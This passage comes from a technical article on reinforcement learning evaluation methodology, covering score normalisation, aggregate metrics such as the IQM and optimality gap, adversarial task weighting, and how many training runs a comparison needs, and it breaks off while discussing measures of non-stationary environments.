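The discount factor used in scoring must be the same for all methods, even if they train with different ones. Suppose an agent earns 1 point at each of 1,000 steps. Its discounted return is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{999}\gamma^k = \frac{1-\gamma^{1000}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is about 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 199 for $\gamma = 0.995$. If each method were scored with its own training discount, two agents with identical behaviour would differ by a factor of two.

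A shared discount still affects the ranking. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that collects 10 points after 10 steps beats one that collects 30 points after 200 steps, by about 9.0 to 4.0. Without discounting, the second policy scores three times as high as the first. Castro notes that most agents optimise a different objective from the undiscounted return reported on Atari. He thinks the mismatch may be desirable as a kind of test, but wants papers to state the discounts used for both training and scoring.

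### Putting environments on one scale

Because raw scores differ so widely between Atari games, papers usually average human-normalised scores instead. If $G$ is the agent's return,

$$x = \frac{G - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{human}} - G_{\text{random}}}.$$

Random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. The reference is the professional games tester whom Mnih and colleagues employed for their 2015 paper. Descriptions of the scale are often looser. For example, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) equates a score of 1 with average human performance. The 2012 benchmark used a non-expert player, whose scores would give a different scale, and world records are much higher than the tester's scores in many games.

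The formula also allows a game in which the human does only slightly better than random play to dominate an average. For example, if random play earns 2 points and the human 30, an agent with 400 points has a normalised score of 14.2.

Many environments have no human score. Jordan and colleagues use performance ratios, which compare a method with a baseline $k$ on environment $j$:

$$g_j(x,k) = \frac{x-a_j}{\mathbb{E}[X_{k,j}]-a_j},$$

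where $x$ is the method's raw score, $a_j$ is the lowest possible score and $\mathbb{E}[X_{k,j}]$ is the baseline's expected score. The ratio treats equal gains in score as equally difficult, which is often false near the top of the scale.

The choice of baseline can also decide which method wins. Suppose the lowest possible score is 0 on two tasks, method A scores 100 and 200, and method B scores 200 and 100. With A as the baseline, A's ratios are 1 and 1, and B's are 2 and 0.5, so B wins with an average of 1.25 to A's 1. With B as the baseline, A wins by the same margin.

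In each environment, *SACHI* sets 0 at the average score of the worst baseline and 1 at that of the best. Adding a very poor baseline widens the scale in the environments where it fails, which shrinks the differences between the other methods there. In the offline study by Omi and colleagues, 1 is the average return in the dataset the agent learned from, so an agent can reach 1 on a poor dataset by matching a poor policy.

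### Summaries of the same eight scores

Suppose a method has one run on each of eight games, with normalised scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 12. A second method scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 4 on the same games in the same order. It is slightly better on seven games and much worse on the last.

| Summary | First method | Second method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
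| Mean | 2.0 | 1.09 | What is the average score if every point counts equally? |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.7 | What score does the method exceed half the time? |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | 0.625 | 0.725 | What is a typical score, leaving out the extremes? |
| Optimality gap, target 1 (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.325 | How far does the method fall short of the target on average? |
| Probability of improvement over the other method | 12.5% | 87.5% | How often does a run of this method win on a randomly chosen game? |
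| Performance profile, read at 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% | What share of runs exceeds a given score? |

**The mean** is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The first method's mean is 2.0, twice the human level, although seven of its eight scores are below that. Without the score of 12, its mean would be 0.57.

**The median** is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of scores is even. Here it is 0.6, the average of 0.5 and 0.7, and it would not change if the three lowest scores all dropped to 0. With several runs per game, papers usually average each game's runs first and then take the median over games.

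**The IQM** is the mean of the middle half of the scores. For the first method, it is $(0.4+0.5+0.7+0.9)/4 = 0.625$. It uses more of the data than the median, and the score of 12 cannot distort it, but the two lowest scores have no effect on it either. With several runs per game, researchers pool all runs before trimming, so the lowest quarter they remove may contain whole games, failed runs of otherwise easy games, or both.

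**The optimality gap** is the average shortfall from a target $\gamma$, a symbol that here has nothing to do with discounting:

$$\mathrm{OG}_\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\gamma-x_i,\,0).$$

For the first method, the shortfalls from 1 add up to 3.2, and dividing by eight gives 0.4. Poor scores count in full, but 1.2 and 12 count the same because neither falls short of 1. The measure also depends on the target, which on Atari is usually the human tester's score.

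**The probability of improvement** compares two methods directly. With $M$ environments, $N$ runs $x_{m,i}$ of one method and $K$ runs $y_{m,j}$ of the other, it is

$$P(X>Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S(x_{m,i},\,y_{m,j}),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The second method's 87.5% hides the size of the differences: it gains 0.1 on each of seven games and loses 8 on the other.

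**The performance profile** is a curve and not a single number. For every threshold $\tau$, it shows the share of runs that score above it, with each environment weighted equally:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,i}>\tau].$$

When no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean. If one method's curve is above the other's at every threshold, the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap can't rank them in the opposite order. In this example the curves cross, because the second method has more runs above 0.5 but none above 4, so the winner depends on the choice of summary. The profile shows that the curves cross, but not which games produced the high or low scores.

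### Weights that decide the winner

These summaries usually weight each environment equally, so the choice of environments affects the result. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* with three agents and three tasks, then add a fourth task nearly identical to the third.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of first three | Average of all four |
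|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

The near-copy reverses the ranking without testing any new skill. Leaving out a task has a similar effect, since it sets that task's weight to zero. Omi and colleagues compared ten methods on 57 datasets for continuous control, then repeatedly drew smaller benchmarks from them at random. With ten datasets, about 25% of the draws gave a different winner from the full set by both IQM and optimality gap. With 20 datasets, 15% did. By searching the draws, they found benchmarks of 10 to 12 datasets that made each of three methods the clear winner in turn.

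Balduzzi and colleagues propose taking the weights out of the researcher's hands. They treat the score table as a game between two players. One chooses a mix of agents and wants a high score, while an opponent chooses the weights on the environments and wants a low one. If $S_{ij}$ is the normalised score of agent $i$ in environment $j$, the players solve

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,q_j\,S_{ij},$$

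where the shares $p_i$ add up to 1, and so do the weights $q_j$. At the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice. Each agent's rating is its average score under the opponent's weights $q^*$. The opponent picks one set of weights for the whole table, the one least favourable to the best mix of agents. If several solutions exist, the method takes the one that spreads its shares and weights most evenly.

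For the three original tasks, the opponent puts about 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and none on task 2. Agents A and C then tie at 85.06, and B gets 85. Adding the near-copy does not change these ratings, although it reversed the order of the simple averages. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies of a task never changes the ratings, because the copies share the original's weight. This makes it safe to include every available task. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) identifies the scheme as a generalisation of maximal lotteries, a voting rule.

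They applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting the human tester as one of the agents. The human tied with the best programs, and they concluded that reports of better-than-human performance came from a suite skewed towards games that suit current agents. The tie shows only that the human belonged to the best mix, because all agents with a positive share at an equilibrium must have equal ratings.

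The weights also depend on which agents are in the table, and a small change in scores can change the equilibrium abruptly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, as when task 2 dropped out above. A user who cares most about one task cannot give it more weight. The scores also still need normalising first. Jordan and colleagues address part of this by letting the opponent choose both the environment and the baseline in the performance ratio, so no method can win through a convenient choice of baseline. In their experiments, this increased the uncertainty in the final scores.

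Adversarial weights are therefore most useful as a check. If a method leads under equal weights but falls behind under adversarial ones, its lead depends on the mix of tasks in the suite. A company that knows how often it will face each task should use those frequencies as weights.

### The dispute over aggregate scores

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM over both the mean and the median because it resists outliers and needs fewer runs than the median for a stable result. The IQM has since become common on Atari. A fixed aggregate also limits selective reporting. *SACHI* observes that with only a table of separate results, a method can look good or bad depending on which entry the reader's attention is drawn to.

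Jordan and colleagues object that the IQM leaves out the lower tail, which matters to anyone who needs a method to work reliably. If a method scores 1.0 in four runs out of five and 0 in the fifth on every game, its IQM is 1.0, because trimming removes every failure. A method that always scores 0.9 has an IQM of 0.9 and ranks lower, although most people would prefer it for controlling a robot.

Jordan and colleagues use the mean instead. This works because their performance ratios generally keep the aggregate between 0 and 1. On Atari, one very large score can hide many failures in the mean, as the score of 12 did above. The optimality gap works better there, since it is 0.2 for the unreliable method and 0.1 for the steady one. Agarwal and colleagues also consider the average of the lowest quarter of scores, and they accept that no single measure is enough.

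Castro co-authored the paper that recommended the IQM, but he prefers game-by-game analysis to any aggregate. He wants researchers to ask which games improved, whether those games have something in common, and whether the pattern matches earlier results. The offline study by Omi and colleagues is good evidence for his view. ACT, a method that predicts short sequences of actions, ranked first overall on continuous control by both IQM and optimality gap. Other methods led on maze navigation with a rolling ball and on robot-hand tasks, so the overall ranking would have been a poor guide to choosing a method for a robot hand. Another method, CQL, ranked last on continuous control but third on Atari.

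As with the PPO programs, some games in a suite of 50 or more will show large differences by luck, and a researcher who looks for a pattern afterwards can nearly always find one. Per-game analysis is therefore useful for suggesting explanations to test with new runs, but a claim that one method is better across the suite still needs an aggregate metric chosen before the results are known.

Publishing every run's score lets readers compute whichever summary fits their question. Even reporting the number of games won alongside the aggregate score helps. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, the new method, MeanQ-BBF, has a 34% higher IQM than an enlarged version of BBF and beats it on 19 of 26 games. It beats the original BBF on only 15, so someone interested in one game has little reason to assume that the newer method will do better on it.

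## How many runs a comparison needs

Any summary score comes from a limited number of runs, and a new set of runs would give a different value. Whether a 10% lead reflects a real difference therefore depends on how much scores vary between runs and how many runs there are.

### Spread and uncertainty

Papers often print an average followed by "±" and a second number, which can be either the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much single runs differ from one another. The standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ runs, measures how far their average is likely to be from the true average. If the standard deviation is 200 points, the standard error is 100 points with four runs and 20 with a hundred, while the standard deviation stays at about 200. Comparing the averages of two methods requires the standard error, or a confidence interval based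 on it, but someone who will train one agent and use it needs to know the standard deviation.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) argue that researchers report the uncertainty of averages but neglect the spread across runs. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 robot control tasks and scored each run by its average return throughout training. Under a standard normality test, only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. Many of the others were skewed or had two separate clusters. With 100 runs the test can detect fairly mild departures from normality, so the distributions that failed it were not necessarily badly misshapen, though some were.

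On pendulum-swingup, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored close to 0. An error bar extending one standard deviation either side of the mean did not reach them. For example, if 30% of runs scored 0 and the rest scored 800, the mean would be 560 and the standard deviation about 367. The bar would run from 193 to 927, which excludes every failed run, and no run would score near the mean.

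Tanaka and Mahmood therefore measure spread with percentiles. If $U^{(x)}$ is the $x$-th percentile of the run scores on one task, their range is

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m} \times 100\%,$$

where $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible returns, or the highest and lowest observed where nobody knows the limits. In the example with 30% failures, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the range is 80%. It covers the middle 90% of runs, so one freak result among a hundred can't change it much.

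On 21 Control Suite tasks, the average range was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, and 12% and 18% for TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment. The supervised image classifiers that Tanaka and Mahmood trained for comparison stayed within 5%. Tanaka and Mahmood left out 27 other tasks on which at least one method did badly even in its 95th-percentile run. A method that always fails has a very narrow range, so a narrow range is good only if the median is also high. Training lengths also differed, from 500,000 steps for the TD-MPC methods to 10 million for PPO.

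Two algorithms can be easy to compare even when their scores vary widely between runs. On the five Atari-5 games, DQN and Rainbow had similar ranges, 17% and 14%. But Rainbow's 5th-percentile run averaged 49, on a scale where 100 is the maximum, while DQN's 95th-percentile run averaged 28. A few runs of each would have been enough to tell them apart.

Estimating percentiles near the extremes takes many runs. With only five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are close to the worst and best run. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest plotting the learning curve of every run and highlighting those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, a method that also works with few runs. The usual plot averages all runs at each time step, so when some runs succeed and others fail, the average curve may not resemble any single run.

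### The power calculation

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how large the gap between the algorithms' scores is relative to the spread across runs. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real gap. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false positive and aim for 80% power.

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and each gets $n$ runs. The difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of experiments to pass that threshold, the true gap $\delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

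$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If a new method is 10% better and single runs have a spread of 20% of the average, then $n = 2 \times 7.84 \times (20/10)^2 = 62.7$, which rounds up to 63 runs per method.

| True gap, in standard deviations of a single run | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 251 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. With five runs per method, a comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. If the standard deviation is 20%, that means an improvement of at least 35%.

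The formula assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution and that $\sigma$ is known. If the scores are skewed or form two clusters, the first assumption is reasonable with 63 runs but doubtful with five. The second also fails with few runs, because the researcher has to estimate $\sigma$ from them. Using a t-distribution to allow for this raises the detectable gap for five runs from 1.8 to about 2.0 standard deviations, so the smallest entries in the table are somewhat too low.

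Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, do the calculation numerically with the t-distribution and Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. They compare two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). If the true gap was as large as the observed one, a one-sided test had a 51% chance of missing it with five runs of each and a 19% chance with ten. They then did ten runs of each and got averages of 3,690 and 5,323 (p = 0.0037). The two-sided formula above would have given 12 runs of each.

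The weak point of such a plan is the pilot study that supplies $\sigma$, because small samples underestimate the standard deviation on average, sometimes by a lot. Colas and colleagues calculate that detecting a true gap of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs. A five-run pilot could easily put $\sigma$ 40% too low, and the calculation would then give only 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the experiment than the calculation gives. Taking $\delta$ from the pilot is also risky, since people tend to follow up pilots in which the new method got lucky. It is safer to set $\delta$ to the smallest gain that would matter to a user.

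Colas and colleagues also measured how often tests find a difference where none exists. Henderson and colleagues had compared a single split of ten identical TRPO runs, whereas Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one version of DDPG and compared them. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more often than the intended 5%, and a test based on bootstrap intervals gave them about 10% of the time. Their paper opens with an example of a false positive, in which two groups of five runs of the same DDPG program differ with p = 0.031.

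### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs a researcher already has. It needs no formula for the standard error, which makes it convenient for aggregates such as the IQM. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a stratified version, which resamples each environment separately. For $M$ games with $N$ runs each, it works as follows:

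1. For each game, draw $N$ scores at random from that game's $N$ scores, putting each one back after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the aggregate from all $M \times N$ drawn scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times.
4. Sort the resulting aggregates. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Three runs of one game allow only ten different resamples, so a bootstrap interval for a single game is crude. Across 26 games there are $10^{26}$ combinations, and the aggregate varies much more smoothly. Because the games stay fixed, the interval reflects how much the result would vary with new runs on the same games, but not the uncertainty about how the methods would compare on other games.

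A confidence interval from very few runs is too narrow because the variance of $N$ scores around their own average is, on average, only $(N-1)/N$ of the true variance. For the mean over many games, an interval from three runs is about 18% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 89% of the time. With ten runs, it does so about 94% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by drawing 10,000 sets of runs from a pool of 200 for DER, the Rainbow variant tuned for short training. Intervals for the median and the IQM contained the true value at close to the stated rate with ten runs, but too rarely with three.

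To compare two methods, the researcher should resample the runs of both, subtract one aggregate from the other each time, and build the interval from the differences. Requiring that the two methods' separate intervals not overlap is a stricter test. If both averages have standard error $s$, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches $3.92s$, but the interval for the difference excludes zero at $2.77s$. For a given gap, the stricter test therefore needs twice as many runs.

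### The reanalysis of Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues used resampling to check published results on Atari 100k, the benchmark on which SimPLe and Rainbow had been compared. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known methods (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games, for 13,000 runs in all. They then drew smaller sets from these runs to see what results a typical number of runs might have produced.

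The median score across games, which most papers quoted, varied so much that the published values were sometimes far from the expected ones. OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. The sample median is also biased when runs are few, because it is the middle value of 26 noisy averages, and noise can change which games fall in the middle. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which is more than a third of SPR's lead of 0.08 over a version of DrQ. The size and direction of the bias depend on the method, so it doesn't cancel in a comparison.

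Another test compared SPR with an artificial competitor, made by raising SPR's own scores by a fixed percentage. Using medians, establishing a 25% advantage took 25 runs per game, and establishing a 10% advantage took 100. The IQM needed far fewer. For medians on this benchmark, the number of runs needed was closer to 50 or 100 than to the 20 or 30 that researchers had informally regarded as enough.

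Results on other suites were similar. Most methods tested on six Control Suite tasks did not consistently rank above the methods they were reported to beat. On the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs each, a number of claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% probability of improvement, which is the chance that the new method wins a single contest against the old one. These percentages reflect the spread of results across runs and do not by themselves put the ranking in doubt. Given enough runs, a method with a 60% chance of winning a single contest can be shown beyond reasonable doubt to be better on average. The ranking would be in doubt if the interval around the 60% included 50%.

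Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests and recommend confidence intervals instead. A result that misses the significance threshold is not evidence that two methods are equal, and with enough runs even a trivial gap becomes significant. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test. In practice the two recommendations are similar, since a 95% interval that excludes zero corresponds to a significant test at the 5% level. But the interval also shows how large the gap might be, so it gives readers more information than a p-value alone.

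### From five runs to a thousand

Jordan and colleagues arrived at much larger numbers. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small environments, such as pole balancing, grid worlds and a simulated pinball table. Most of the algorithms were classical, with PPO the main exception. They ran each algorithm-environment pair about 334,000 times, which gave them a nearly exact estimate of its true performance. From these runs they drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, and computed bootstrap intervals for each.

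A study counted as a failure if any of its eight intervals missed the true aggregate score. When all environments and baselines had equal weight, it took 50 to 100 runs per pair to bring the failure rate down to the intended 5%. With adversarial weights on both, ten runs were enough, but only because the intervals were so wide that they seldom distinguished the methods. Even at 100 runs, the intervals averaged 0.15 wide with equal weights and 0.18 with adversarial weights, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 1.

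Agarwal and colleagues found ten runs sufficient for reliable intervals. Jordan and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring all eight intervals to hold at once, so they divided the permitted error by 112, the number of algorithm–environment pairs. Each interval limit then depends on the most extreme 0.02% of the resampled scores, or about two of their 10,000 resamples, and a bootstrap from few runs is least accurate at the extremes. Computing their scores also requires dividing by a baseline's average, which is itself an estimate.

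Naming the best algorithm took hundreds or even thousands of runs when the leading methods were close. It took far fewer with three algorithms whose scores clearly differed, and adding environments generally reduced the uncertainty. The numbers were high partly because an algorithm counted as best only if no other algorithm's interval overlapped with its own. By the arithmetic above, this criterion requires roughly twice as many runs as testing the difference directly, and the correction for 112 pairs roughly triples that number. Some correction is unavoidable, though. When Jordan and colleagues divided by eight instead of 112, the intervals failed more often, particularly in small studies.

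The experiment by Tomilin and colleagues seems to support using far fewer runs. They trained eight methods 20 times on each of the eight easiest CRAX tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added runs. The table compares their results, as a percentage of the average score, with the half-width a t-distribution gives for normally distributed scores.

| Runs | Theoretical half-width, in standard deviations of a single run | Half-width on CRAX |
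|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 | about 90% |
| 3 | 2.48 | about 40% |
| 5 | 1.24 | about 22% |
| 10 | 0.72 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |
| 20 | 0.47 | still about 30% on the hardest |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. But confidence intervals narrow steeply at first in any environment, because two or three runs give almost no information about the spread. After that, the width falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Diminishing returns from further runs therefore don't show that the interval is narrow enough.

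If the theoretical column applies, a half-width of 22% at five runs implies a spread of about 18% between single runs. Detecting a 10% improvement on one task would then take about 51 runs per method. The CRAX results are therefore compatible with those of Jordan and colleagues. Five runs can establish a gap of 40% on a typical CRAX task, but ranking eight methods that differ by a few per cent takes hundreds of runs. The 18% is only a rough average, because the percentages combine rewards and safety costs from all eight methods.

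The CRAX experiment also shows the risk of stopping early. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. A researcher who stopped there would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Getting more from the same runs

**Paired seeds** can reduce the number of runs if the two methods share some of their luck. Suppose run 1 of both methods uses the same seed, run 2 another, and so on, and the researcher analyses the differences within pairs. If the paired scores have correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

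$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 63 runs to 32. But giving two programs the same seed often produces very little correlation. Once the agents choose different actions, they see different data, and the same random numbers serve different purposes. Agarwal and colleagues add that even the same program may give different results with the same seed, because some computations on graphics processors vary from one execution to the next. Pairing is more likely to help when the seed controls something that affects both methods throughout training, such as the set of generated levels. The researcher can estimate the correlation $\rho$ in the pilot, and must then keep each pair together when resampling.

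Fixing the seeds also doesn't make a result more general. Agarwal and colleagues point out that particular seeds may suit one method better than another, and that readers want to know how the methods perform with different seeds. A paired comparison therefore still requires many seeds, chosen before anyone sees the results.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of runs needed. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The same correction left only Chopper Command significant among the PPO programs. In the example with a 10% gain and a 20% spread, ten comparisons raise the requirement from 63 runs to 107, and testing each of 57 Atari games separately raises it to 139. Choosing one aggregate score and one main baseline in advance avoids most of this increase, because it leaves only one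 comparison to test.

**Sequential testing** lets a researcher stop as soon as the answer is clear. But testing at the 5% level after each batch of runs is a mistake, because the chance of a false positive grows with every test, to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. Stopping when the interval looks narrow has a similar flaw, as the three agreeing runs on Reacher Reach show.

AdaStop, a procedure that Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues introduced in 2023 for deep reinforcement learning, corrects for testing repeatedly as runs are added. The researcher fixes the batch size and the maximum number of batches beforehand, then trains one batch of runs for every method. For each pair of methods, a permutation test compares the observed gap with the gaps produced by shuffling the method labels among the runs. If the observed gap is extreme enough, the pair is settled. Each method in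 an unsettled pair gets another batch, until every pair is settled or the maximum is reached. The test's thresholds keep the chance of even one false positive, across all pairs and all rounds of testing, below the chosen level.

Permutation tests don't assume a normal distribution, so they suit the skewed and two-cluster scores that Tanaka and Mahmood found, but they need a minimum number of runs. With three runs per method, the six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 10%, and no result on a single environment can be significant at the 5% level. With five runs per method, there are 252 possible splits and the smallest p-value is 0.8%. Sequential testing saves the most runs when the gap between methods is large. When two methods are nearly equal, it uses the maximum number of runs and ends without a verdict, which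 does not prove them equal.

### Language models and small test sets

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Evaluating the trained models on a short test adds further noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each with different seeds, which affected only how the trained models sampled their answers. On AIME'24, a competition paper with 30 questions, one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, and scores varied by up to 15 points from one evaluation to the next.

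They then re-evaluated published models under the same conditions, testing each model ten times on the small tests. Several of these models were trained with reinforcement learning from the same small version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation across evaluations.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
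| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the re-evaluation, Open-RS2's lead on AIME'24 is 2.6 points, slightly less than the 2.9-point standard error of the difference. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is about three standard errors, and it also holds on the newer AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most models trained from the same starting point showed no significant improvement, but that reinforcement learning brought consistent gains when it started from models that had not yet learned to reason at length.

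These results compare finished models and not training methods. If a researcher trains a model $n$ times and evaluates each result $k$ times on the same questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{nk}.$$

Averaging ten evaluations of one trained model reduces the variance from evaluation to a tenth, but does not reduce the variance between training runs. A claim that one method is better than another therefore still needs several training runs of each.

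The choice of questions also adds noise, which repeating the evaluation can't reduce. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), gives the 95% margin for a model that answers about half the questions correctly as ±16 points with 36 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. Part of this error cancels when both models answer the same questions. But picking the best of many checkpoints on a small test brings back the selection bias that affects tuning. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

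Several papers from 2026 measured the variation between training runs. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), coding agents tried to improve a language model with 4 billion parameters, and most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points, with a maximum of 6.9. With one agent, the average mathematics score fell from 65.3 to 58.7, but the standard deviation was 5.6, so with only three runs the drop could be due to chance. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) repeated one training recipe with a second seed, and scores differed by at most 2.1 points on every test except one, where they differed by 4.0. Two runs are too few to estimate the spread, but they are enough to show that a one-point gain is not good evidence of improvement.

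*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that it tested. Confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both run counts fit the power formula with a spread of about five points. For the same spread, Verma calculates 16 runs for a gain of five points, 44 for three and 99 for two.

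Reducing the spread between seeds can be more efficient than adding runs, because the number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the spread. In one of Verma's experiments, models stored with 4-bit numbers varied about a third as much between seeds as models with 16-bit numbers, so the comparison needed about 7 runs instead of 56. The lower number is enough only for claims about the 4-bit version, since a change that works there may not work at full precision.

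## How an environment can change, and by how much

The comparisons so far used environments whose rules stay the same throughout a run. In practice, customers change their habits and robot joints wear out, so researchers also want to know which methods adapt when the rules change. A test of this has to separate changes in the environment from ordinary randomness and from the shifts in data that every learner causes as its own behavior changes.

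### Shifting data under fixed rules

An agent's data and learning targets shift during training even in a fixed environment. Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal worth 1 point and trains with a discount factor of 0.99. DQN's target for stepping onto the square next to the goal is 0 until the agent has learned that square's value. Afterwards the target is 0.99, although the state, action and reward are the same.

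These shifts can cause a lasting loss of plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning from new data. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) reviews evidence that agents overfit to the data they collect early, while their policy is still poor, and then adjust less to later data. Other researchers attribute the loss to value estimates that diverge early in training. Under either explanation, a network can lose plasticity even in an environment that never changes. Poor scores late in a changing environment are therefore weak evidence that the agent failed to adapt to the change, unless the same agent does well in a fixed version over the same number of steps.

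Randomness is also compatible with fixed rules. A researcher can check this in a simulator by restoring the same state at two points in training, taking the same action many times, and comparing how often each next state and reward occurs. If the frequencies agree for every state and action, the environment is stationary, however noisy it is. For example, suppose a motor executes a random action $\tilde a$ close to the chosen action $a$, with probability density $\rho(\tilde a \mid a)$. Bordne and Biedenkapp point out that the noise simply becomes part of the transition probabilities:

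$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \int P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)\,\rho(\tilde a \mid a)\,d\tilde a.$$

$P'$ is as constant as $P$. Noise in the observations, by contrast, hides part of the state and makes the problem partially observable, but the rules of that problem don't change either.

A Procgen agent constantly meets new levels, but they come from a fixed distribution. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) distinguishes this variety between episodes from non-stationarity in its survey of agents that adapt through their recent history without further training. An agent that can handle any new task that stays fixed may still fail when the task changes halfway through its experience, because it then has to decide which earlier evidence still applies.

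Whether an environment is stationary depends partly on what counts as the state. If a hidden switch flips the rewards with a constant probability, including the switch in the state makes the process stationary and partially observable. Benchmark designers usually call such an environment non-stationary, because the agent can't see the switch and each setting lasts for many episodes.

### Two measures of change

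A changing environment can be written as a sequence of decision processes, one for each episode $t = 1, \dots, K$:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_t, r_t, \gamma \rangle.$$

Here $P_t$ gives the transition probabilities in episode $t$ and $r_t$ the expected rewards. In a stationary environment, all the $\mathcal{M}_t$ are the same. Run and Ding also let the observations, available actions and discount factor change. Their $t$ counts single steps, so the rules can change within an episode.

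The simplest measure is the number of change points. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, use it for environments that stay fixed between abrupt changes:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{K-1} \mathbb{1}\left[r_{t+1} \neq r_t \ \text{or}\ P_{t+1} \neq P_t\right].$$

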